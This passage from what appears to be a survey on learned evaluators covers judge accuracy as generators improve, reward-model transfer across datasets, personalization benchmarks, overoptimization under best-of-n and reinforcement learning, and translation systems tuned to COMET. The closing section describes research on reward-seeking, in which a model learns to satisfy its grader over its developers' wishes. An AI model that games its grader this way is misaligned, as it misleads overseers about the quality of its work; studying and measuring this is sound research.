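The drop on new questions has a different cause, probably that the judges learned some of the answers during training. The new questions were no harder, since the models scored almost the same on both sets before fine-tuning, with an average difference of 0.3 points. A judge that has memorized the answer to a mathematics problem can grade any new response to it. The best judge on DeepScaleR, Mistral-24B trained with the combined recipe on strong responses, scored 81.3% on training questions and 71.1% on new ones. A developer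 who tested it with new responses to old questions would overstate its accuracy on new questions by about ten points.

### Answer keys and human judgments

Singh and colleagues take their labels from answer keys rather than from people, so the criterion stays fixed and the labels don't depend on an annotator's mood or background. The benefit of retraining therefore shows that a judge can fall behind newer generators even when what counts as a good answer hasn't changed.

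Results scored against an answer key are less informative about how quickly a judge fitted to human preferences falls behind. An answer key gives full credit to a correct answer reached through bad reasoning, which a careful reader might reject. People also care about tone, clarity and how much detail they wanted. Judging those may depend less on the ability to solve the problem, so the loss in accuracy could be smaller. It could also be larger, because people may come to expect more as models improve, so the standard would change too. The BLEURT experiment used human ratings and found that skewed training data hurt performance, but it only simulated newer systems by selecting better translations from a single year.

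The design also leaves out some important comparisons. Both responses in a pair come from the same generator, so the results don't show how well a judge compares an old model with a new one. Each pair also needs one right and one wrong answer, which excludes any question that a generator answers correctly in all 20 attempts. As models become more reliable, more of their errors will be rare mistakes on such questions.

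### Evidence from 2026

Singh and colleagues' strong generators date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. Li and colleagues come closest to a replication with newer models. They first tested seven prompted judges on flawed answers written by GPT-4o. For 200 of the questions, they then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers, using the same instructions and the same correct answers for comparison. Every judge's accuracy fell on all five measures, by an average of 17.8 points. It fell most for fabricated facts, by 22 to 40 points.

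GPT-4o had rated the two sets of flaws about equally subtle, so a model's difficulty ratings may not show that a test has become harder. The ranking of the judges stayed mostly the same, with Spearman correlations of 0.84 to 1.00 on four of the five measures. The correlation was only 0.25 for missing qualifications, but the judges' scores on that measure were close together. An older test set could therefore still show which judges are better but greatly overstate how many errors they would catch.

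These judges were not fine-tuned on GPT-4o's flawed answers, so harder answers are a more likely explanation than outdated training. The flaws were also deliberate, and a model's accidental errors may be easier or harder to spot.

For reward models, part of the problem can be a badly set threshold. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared how 19 reward models scored mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 passed a larger share of the stronger model's wrong answers. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, that number fell to 9, about what chance would produce. The reward models had been giving the stronger model higher scores for right and wrong answers alike.

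This repair requires some known correct answers from the new generator. It also works only for evaluators that compare a score with a threshold. Singh and colleagues' judges choose between two responses, so they have no threshold to adjust.

### Updating a judge

Retraining from scratch for every new generation of models is expensive. Singh and colleagues tried a cheaper method, continual training, in which a judge already trained on weak responses makes one further pass through strong ones. They tested it only on DeepScaleR and only with DPO. Accuracy on strong responses was:

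| Judge | Weak responses only | Weak, then strong | Strong responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that continual training gives a more balanced judge, and that for Ministral and Mistral the remaining benefit of full retraining approaches zero. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because full retraining was still about four points better for all three judges and only Llama improved much. Future-proofing scores rose for all three, but Ministral's rose because its accuracy fell by 1.1 points on weak responses and stayed the same on strong ones.

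The outcome also depends on a setting that controls how close DPO keeps the judge to its starting point. With a looser setting, Mistral's accuracy on strong responses fell to 62.4%, below that of the judge that had never been updated. The update used one training pass, compared with three for full retraining, so a longer update might do better.

Two newer results are more encouraging. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a judge that trains alongside the model it scores. Over successive updates, its accuracy on the fixed benchmark RM-Bench rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, mostly through gains on hard pairs. The benchmark doesn't measure accuracy on the improving model's own outputs, but the result shows that a judge can be updated repeatedly without losing general ability. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues on two robot tasks. Refitting the reward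 model to the robot's latest attempts gave final success rates 8 to 12 points higher than keeping the reward model fixed.

Users of prompted judges usually can't retrain them, so they switch to a newer version of the same model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested such upgrades on judging whether a document is relevant to a search. With the prompt unchanged, newer versions were not consistently better, and some misjudged items that their predecessors had judged correctly.

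A new version of a judge can also change which proposals are selected without changing the average score much. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. The judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so much of that selection must have depended on how ties were broken. Rescaling a new version's scores to match the old ones corrected the average but did little to restore individual proposals' scores.

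## Changing prompts, responses and preferences: reward models across datasets

Singh and colleagues could change the generators while keeping the questions and the answer key fixed. A developer who trains a reward model on one preference dataset and uses it on another rarely has that control. The datasets usually differ in their prompts, the systems that wrote the responses, the people who compared them and the instructions those people followed.

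Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained reward models on three preference datasets and tested each on six. In HH-RLHF, people compared replies from an AI assistant in conversations of several turns. In Arena, visitors to a public website voted between two chatbots. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 picked the better response, so a reward model trained on it learns another model's preferences. Some of the results for reward models built on the small language model Gemma-2B were:

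| Training set | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Arena | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on Reddit and news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.4% | 67.4% | 63.9% | 55.2% |
| Arena | 54.2% | 74.1% | 66.2% | 58.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 58.0% | 74.4% | 77.7% | 62.5% |

The losses are large but uneven. A model trained on Arena could barely predict the choices in HH-RLHF, while training on HH-RLHF carried over to Arena fairly well. The model trained on GPT-4's choices in UltraFeedback predicted Arena's human votes as well as the model trained on those votes. UltraFeedback has about 340,000 comparisons and Arena has 22,000, so the extra data may have made up for the mismatch between GPT-4's choices and human votes.

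### Separating the two kinds of shift

A drop in a reward model's accuracy between datasets combines the effects of different prompts and responses (covariate shift) and different criteria for judging them. Suppose two groups of annotators judge the same pairs of responses, without ties, and agree on 75% of them. A reward model that perfectly reproduces the first group's choices will be 100% accurate on that group's labels and 75% accurate on the second group's.

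Real reward models also make mistakes. Let a be the model's accuracy on the first group's labels and g the rate at which the two groups agree. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the groups' disagreements, then

accuracy for the second group = a·g + (1 − a)(1 − g)

The second term is there because a mistake on a disputed pair happens to match the second group's choice.

Suppose a reward model scores 90% on its source data and 65% on a target dataset that the second group labeled. If g is 0.75 on the target pairs, the formula gives a = 0.80. The model would have scored 80% on the target pairs if the first group had labeled them, so 10 points of the drop come from unfamiliar material and 15 from the different criterion. To separate these two causes, the developer needs the first group to label a sample of the target pairs, because the 65% alone is also compatible with a model that matches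 the first group's labels perfectly (a = 1, g = 0.65) or with two groups that never disagree (a = 0.65, g = 1).

The criterion for judging responses can change even when the annotators and responses stay the same. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes cases in which people's ratings of individual responses implied one order and their direct comparisons implied another. It attributes these conflicts to systematic differences between the two feedback methods. A dataset's responses also limit what its labels can reveal. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the labels cannot show whether people like formality. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) therefore analyze the preferences a dataset can measure separately from those its annotators express.

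In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) removed some of these differences by using the same test for every reward model. They trained separate scoring layers on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, using the same frozen language model underneath. They then tested all four versions on UltraFeedback prompts and responses, with labels from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Accuracy was 82.2% after training on UltraFeedback, 78.4% after SHP, 74.8% after PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.0% after HH-RLHF.

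Pukdee and colleagues link these losses partly to coverage, or how well the training comparisons span the differences between responses that matter in the test. PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF concentrate on safety and had the poorest coverage of UltraFeedback's general requests. SHP had better coverage than UltraFeedback's own training data but still scored lower, which they attribute to SHP's smaller gaps between the scores of good and bad responses. Four datasets are weak evidence for a theory with two explanatory factors, and their training labels also reflect four different criteria.

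### Translated prompts and responses

An older experiment, reported in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), comes closer to a pure covariate shift. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues took an open reward model trained partly on Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of summaries, and used software to translate the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Translation shouldn't change which summary is better, although a clumsy translation may hide the difference.

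They measured accuracy and calibration. A reward model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of one point means a confidence of 73%, so a calibrated model should be right on 73% of the pairs with that lead. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts pairs into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

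ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · | average confidence in bin m − accuracy in bin m |

For example, suppose a model has an average confidence of 70% on 60 pairs and gets 70% of them right, and has an average confidence of 90% on another 40 pairs and gets 65% of them right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 25 = 10 percentage points.

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
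| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Changing the responses affected both accuracy and calibration more than changing the prompts did. One likely reason is that both responses in a pair share a prompt, and the choice depends only on the difference between their scores. An unfamiliar prompt that raises or lowers both scores equally doesn't change the choice.

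A less reassuring explanation is that the reward model made little use of the prompt. LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words in the prompts at random, at increasing rates. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected. A model that can pick the better summary when the post has been replaced by random words must be relying mostly on the summaries.

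Slightly corrupting the responses reduced accuracy faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy corruption, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. Better calibration doesn't mean the model judged the responses well, because a model that assigns 50% to every pair and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated. It's also unclear whether the original human choices still apply to heavily scrambled text. The study covers one reward model and one kind of task, so the sizes of these effects may differ for current models.

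### Explicit and implicit reward models

Lin and colleagues ran their tests across datasets mainly to compare explicit reward models, which have an output layer for the score, with implicit ones, whose score is how much training raised the probability of a response. They trained both types from three language models on each of three datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations, the accuracies were:

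| Type | Matched test | Other five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Implicit | 76.7% | 63.5% |

Explicit and implicit reward models were equally accurate on data like their training data. On other data, the implicit type did worse in over 90% of the experiments. Across Lin and colleagues' five shifted settings, two of which changed only the prompts or only the responses, it trailed by 3% on average and by 7% at most. This gives developers some reason to prefer the explicit type, but both types lost at least ten points when the dataset changed.

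Razin and colleagues showed that an implicit model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to produce them. This counts against one proposed explanation, that an implicit model has a harder job because its score is tied to its probability of writing the response. To give correct answers a lead of δ points, training only has to multiply their probability by e^(δ/β), where β is the constant in the implicit score. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000, so an answer that started at one in a trillion trillion would still almost never appear.

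They confirmed this with a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model never produced a correct route, but on new networks it distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model at 98.0%.

Razin and colleagues' own explanation, that implicit models depend more on exact wording, comes from following a single training step. Suppose training adjusts only the last layer of the model, and write h(y) for the internal representation of a response y, which is a list of numbers. After a step on a pair with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, an explicit model's score for some other response changes by approximately

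Δr(y) ≈ c · h(y) · ( h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) )

where c is positive and the second dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. The score rises if y resembles the chosen response more than the rejected one. The exact words matter only through the representation.

For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of words, one from y and one from a training response. When the two words match, a similar context has the same effect as in the explicit model, but when they differ, the effect can reverse, especially if either word would have fitted in the other's place. This is because the probabilities for the next word must add up to one, so making "certainly" more likely at one point in a reply can make "yes" less likely there. In a simplified case with one-word responses, Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on words absent from training, however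 long it trains.

The evidence from realistic data is weaker. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit models averaged 66.5% on paraphrased and translated responses, and the implicit models averaged 60.2%. But the explicit models had dropped further from their scores on the matched test, by 8.7 points compared with 4.4 for the implicit models. The implicit models already scored lower on the matched test. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the same weakness, because new responses always use somewhat different words.

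The advantage of explicit models may not extend to every subject. Razin and colleagues found that implicit models trained on UltraFeedback did better on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on the same dataset and found the opposite on RewardBench's reasoning questions, where the explicit model scored 83.0% and the implicit model 71.7%. The studies used different language models and training settings, so factors other than the type of reward model could also explain the results.

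### A benchmark with 49 kinds of request

Benchmarks that cover many kinds of request can show where a reward model fails. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) contains over 18,000 pairs of responses from 37 helpfulness scenarios and 12 harmlessness scenarios. Most prompts came from real conversations, and 14 language models wrote the responses. GPT-4 listed five features of a good answer to each prompt, then scored every response from 1 to 5. Zhou and colleagues left out pairs with a large gap in score because they would have been too easy. They also tested whether an evaluator could rank one good response above every weaker one in a list.

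Performance varied most on harmlessness. In scenarios involving sex, some evaluators scored above 70% while others did worse than random guessing. All were weak on privacy and intellectual property. Among the ten best evaluators, rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness were negatively correlated (−0.57), which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between the two goals.

Selection probably explains part of that negative correlation, because an evaluator that is weak on one goal can reach the top ten overall only if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 evaluators in the published leaderboard, average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness have a rank correlation of about +0.67. Evaluators that judged helpfulness well therefore usually judged harmlessness well too, although the order among the best depended on the goal.

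The scores measure agreement with GPT-4, whose choices matched those of human annotators on 75.4% of a sample of the helpfulness pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest pairwise score for helpfulness, at 83.8%. If the sample is representative, Claude's agreement with people could be anywhere from 59% to 92%. It would be 59% if Claude differed from GPT-4 only on pairs where GPT-4 agreed with people, and 92% if it differed only where GPT-4 disagreed with them. Differences of a few points on this leaderboard are therefore weak evidence of which evaluator is closer to human judgment.

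### Preferences that depend on the user

Most benchmarks have one correct choice per pair, regardless of who is asking. *RMGAP* changes the correct choice by changing the prompt. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses that differ in style, for example in how formal, technical or concise they are. Language models then wrote four prompts per item, each designed to make a different response the best. In an item about armed robbery, one prompt requests a precise legal definition and another requests an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

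This design detects evaluators that ignore the prompt. For any two of the four responses, each should be preferred under its own prompt, so an evaluator that always prefers the same one is right exactly half the time. Such an evaluator also picks the best of the four only 25% of the time.

The best of 24 evaluators, the 8-billion-parameter reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, chose correctly in 70.0% of pairs and picked the best of four responses 49.2% of the time. A much larger prompted model, Qwen3-235B, did about equally well when asked to rank all four responses, but its ranking stayed the same across three wordings of a prompt only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the Skywork model. Two models from the Tulu 3 project, built on the same language model, repeated the earlier pattern: the explicit reward model scored 62.7% on pairs and the implicit one 55.4%, not far above the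 50% an evaluator would score if it ignored the prompt.

*RMGAP* covers only differences in style, and people inspected only a fifth of its items. Its prompts also state the preference the evaluator needs to know, whereas users often leave theirs unstated.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of responses built around such cases. Each pair answers a real question that came with a list of points the user wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a "chosen" response that covered the points and a "rejected" one that avoided them. Human raters scored both kinds highly on factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the user's points, however, the chosen responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

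The evaluators saw the question and the responses, but not the user's history or list of points. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, at 72% to 76% depending on the subject, compared with 67% to 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 65% to 71% for GPT-5.1. No evaluator can infer an individual's wishes from information it doesn't have, though Ma and colleagues describe these results as a failure to personalize. The scores above 50% show mainly that what one user wants overlaps with what most people want. The rejected responses also had slightly lower general helpfulness ratings, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones, and an evaluator could use that difference without knowing anything about the user.

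Adding the user's past questions to the input lowered accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely preferences. When Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, received the user's actual list of preferences, its verdicts matched the direction of the human ratings on 97.5% of pairs. This was an easy test, because Gemini had written the responses to satisfy or avoid the preferences on that list. Still, the result suggests that the evaluators erred on these pairs mostly because they lacked the list, not because they were unable to apply it.

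### Whose judgments an accuracy figure describes

When preferences differ, no single evaluator can agree with everyone, so anyone reporting its accuracy has to say whose judgments it was measured against. In the example of two groups that agree on 75% of pairs, an evaluator that gives everyone the same verdict can score 100% for one group and 75% for the other, or 87.5% for both. In either case, it can't do better for one group without doing worse for the other.

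Pooling the labels hides this choice. If 80% of the labels come from the first group, an evaluator that always sides with that group has a pooled accuracy of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 75 = 95%. The one that treats both groups equally has 87.5%. A developer who selects for pooled accuracy will choose the first evaluator and cannot tell from the 95% that it is wrong on a quarter of the pairs for the smaller group.

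Calibration depends on the mix of annotators in the same way. Pukdee and colleagues proved that, with enough data, Bradley-Terry training recovers the probability that the labels favor one response over another, or the closest approximation the formula allows. On a pair that divides the two groups, the reward model would learn a probability of 80% for the larger group's choice. That is well calibrated for the original mix of annotators, but if only members of the smaller group use the system, the correct probability is zero. If the two groups of annotators were the same size, the model would learn 50%, just as it would if every annotator were undecided.

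## Optimizing against the evaluator

The shifts described so far came from changes in the subject, the systems being scored or the people judging. Optimizing against an evaluator creates a shift by itself. When developers keep only the outputs that the evaluator scores highly, or train a language model to produce more of them, the outputs move away from the evaluator's training data and toward whatever it overrates. Past some point, the score keeps rising while quality levels off or falls. This is called overoptimization, and researchers often describe it as a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

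### Best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

The simplest way to optimize against an evaluator is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model doesn't change, but users see a different distribution of responses.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which a wider search replaced a right answer with a wrong one that the evaluator overrated. A small reward model chose among responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses it picked "A sponge", and from 100 it picked a sentence about a tornado. It gave the sponge 0.23 and the tornado 0.90. A much larger reward model, which served as the standard of quality, gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34.

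To measure how far optimization has moved the responses from their original distribution, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π₀(y) is the probability of response y before optimization and π(y) is its probability afterwards. Suppose a chatbot has two possible responses, a short one it gives 90% of the time and a long one it gives 10% of the time. If optimization makes them equally likely, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats. A divergence of zero means that the probabilities have not changed.

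For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n, as long as no two responses tie:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the share of the original responses that a response outscores. Before selection, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n responses has a probability density of n·uⁿ⁻¹, and substituting this into the definition gives the formula. Picking the best of 4 responses moves the distribution by 0.64 nats, and picking the best of 100 moves it by 3.6. When n is large, each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples.

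### Why ordinary noise cannot make quality fall

Suppose an evaluator's score X̂ is the true quality X plus random noise Z. A high score can come from high quality or from lucky noise, so selecting on the score selects for both. If X and Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of a response with score x̂ is

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

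With averages of zero and equal variances, the fraction at the end is one half, so a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. Expected quality still rises with the score, but half as fast. More noise makes the fraction smaller but never negative, so noise of this kind can't make expected quality fall as the score rises.

Other kinds of error can. A hypothetical second evaluator measures quality perfectly, except that it adds ten points to the one response in a thousand that contains a certain phrase, whatever that response's quality. The table shows the expected quality of the selected response, in standard deviations above the average.

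| Responses sampled | Evaluator with normal noise | Evaluator with a rare ten-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

With 10 or 100 samples, the phrase rarely appears, and the second evaluator picks better responses. With 1,000 samples, at least one response contains the phrase 63% of the time, and the evaluator picks such a response even if it is mediocre. With 10,000, the developer is in effect choosing only among responses that contain the phrase.

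Errors can also grow as optimization proceeds. Gao and colleagues give the example of an evaluator that uses length as a shortcut for judging quality. Optimization itself shifts the data to where the shortcut fails, by making answers so long that more length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues expect such failures outside the training distribution to explain most of the fall in quality they measured.

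### The rise and fall of quality

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of overoptimization in language models. The experiment needed far more labels than people could affordably supply, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses, used 90% of the pairs to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized the responses of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each small reward model and tracked the gold model's scores.

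They optimized both by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Either way, the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original language model. α describes how fast R rises at first, and β how strongly further optimization reduces it. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several functional forms rather than deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

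With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve looks like this:

| Responses sampled | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.61 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

Quality peaks where the slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero, at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. Drawing 16 samples already achieves 79% of the maximum gain. At d = 5 the selected responses are no better than unselected ones, but nobody will draw the 200 billion samples per prompt needed to get there, so best-of-n sampling is unlikely to eliminate the whole gain with these values.

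Reinforcement learning can move much further because each update starts from the result of the last. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e^(α/β). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 2.7 and the return to zero at 7.4. The constants differ between the two methods, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n sampling both to improve quality and to damage it. The same number of nats therefore represents different amounts of optimization under the two methods. The methods looked more alike at equal scores from the small reward model.

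Larger reward models held up better under optimization, with β shrinking smoothly as they grew. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion. It was no more prone to overoptimization, and its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

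The main limit of the experiment is that a large reward model, the gold model, stood in for people. The curves measure the gap between a small reward model and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and human judgment. The riddle shows that this second gap exists. After 30,000 samples, the answer the small model scored highest was about a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge. Both models also came from the GPT-3 family and may share errors, in which case human judgment could diverge from the small model's score sooner than the gold score did.

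The same rise and fall occurs in training methods that use no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two related methods to train language models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on human choices between Reddit summaries. GPT-4, which is also only a substitute for human judges, judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. With looser limits on divergence, quality peaked after about a quarter of the training data and then declined. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well.

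### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. Their result is that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Whichever is smaller, log M or K, sets the ceiling.

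Their model treats the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. The proof combines two limits on the gain:

1. A method that stays within K nats of the original distribution can gain at most σ√(2K), even if it knows the quality of every response.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data carry no information about the rest, so no method can do better on average than picking the best of those 2pM. The best of m normal draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 ln m).

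Together they give

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that comes within a constant factor of this bound, by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses. The bound still holds when the comparisons are noisy.

More optimization needs exponentially more data because the best of many draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. A developer can use a budget of K nats only if ln(1 + 2pM) is at least K, so the number of comparisons, M, has to grow in proportion to e^K. Going from 5 to 10 nats takes about 150 times as many comparisons and raises the ceiling by only 41%. Doubling the ceiling means going from 5 to 20 nats, which takes about 3.3 million times as many comparisons.

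The bound limits how much quality can improve, but it doesn't imply that quality will fall. If a developer knew exactly how uncertain each score was, quality could level off without ever falling. Quality falls when the developer optimizes for unreliable high scores as if they were reliable.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

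This is good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve based on log M, without the square root, explained 99.0%. It fit slightly better than √(log M) when noise flipped about a third of the labels, though the difference was not statistically significant. The square root's advantage was clearer with the larger reward models. Each fit had a free starting point and slope, so the experiment tested the shape of the curve, not the constants in the bound.

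### Translation systems tuned to a metric

Translation developers routinely optimize against learned metrics, often through minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The system generates many candidate translations of a sentence and scores each against the others with a metric such as COMET. It then outputs the candidate with the highest average score, roughly the one most similar to the rest.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this method to find errors that COMET overlooks. They drew 100 candidates for each of about 2,000 sentences, half from German to English and half in the other direction. Choosing by COMET changed the year a musician left a band from 1970 to 1980, and turned the name Tebboune into Tebboene. The share of numbers that were wrong depended heavily on the metric:

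| Metric used to choose the translation | Numbers translated wrongly |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

BLEU and chrF++ only compare wording, so they penalize any wrong number, whereas COMET gives little weight to differences that rarely mattered in its training data. An earlier WMT test did not reveal the problem because it only compared a correct translation with a copy containing swapped numbers, and COMET mostly scored the correct one higher. Ranking 100 candidates with different flaws also requires weighing a wrong number against clumsy phrasing, and COMET gave the wrong number too little weight. Retraining it on artificial examples of such errors helped but did not eliminate the problem. Part of the problem may be specific to MBR decoding, where COMET compares translations with other machine translations instead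 of human references.

The metric's score also becomes less trustworthy once a system has used it to choose translations. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) applied MBR decoding to a translation model called Tower, with 20 candidates per sentence. For English to Chinese, choosing by COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. By an existing rule of thumb, people should prefer a system with a COMET gain that large more than 90% of the time. Earlier human evaluations found that MBR decoding with learned metrics improves translations, so the gain is probably real but smaller than COMET suggests. BLEU may understate quality by penalizing good translations that use different words from the reference.

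A version of Tower that used COMET to choose its translations entered WMT's 2024 competition. It ranked first in all 11 of its language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation. The automatic rankings used metrics related to COMET rather than COMET itself. These metrics have similar training data and designs, so they tend to overrate the same translations.

Pombal and colleagues tested whether a developer can avoid the bias by switching metrics, and found that switching to a related metric brought no benefit. They used soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well each metric reproduced human comparisons between Tower and other systems. COMET scored 0.828 and three related metrics scored 0.820 to 0.822. When they compared Tower only with other strong systems, COMET scored 0.678 and the related metrics about 0.65.

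The paper's own correction predicts what COMET's score would have been without the optimization. It learns how COMET relates to other metrics on translations that COMET did not help to choose, and applies that relationship to Tower. This raised accuracy among strong systems slightly, to 0.685.

Using a metric to select training data did less damage than using it to select final translations. Pombal and colleagues trained small models, each on 80,000 examples chosen from 10 million using one of three metrics. Each metric, or those closely related to it, tended to give higher scores to the model trained on its own selection. But most metrics, including BLEU, scored all three models above one trained on random examples.

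The following year's competition had a similar case. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favor systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in that ranking in all but one language pair, but people then rated it considerably lower than the top systems, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). Tuning to a metric would produce this mismatch, though the mismatch doesn't prove that the developers tuned their system that way.

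### Models that learn what the grader rewards

MBR decoding finds a metric's blind spots without representing the metric. A capable language model could instead learn what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It defines a grader as any automatic process that scores a model's outputs, including reward models and simpler checks such as software tests.

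Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and the company's leadership preferred double ones. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If the first copy then uses single quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

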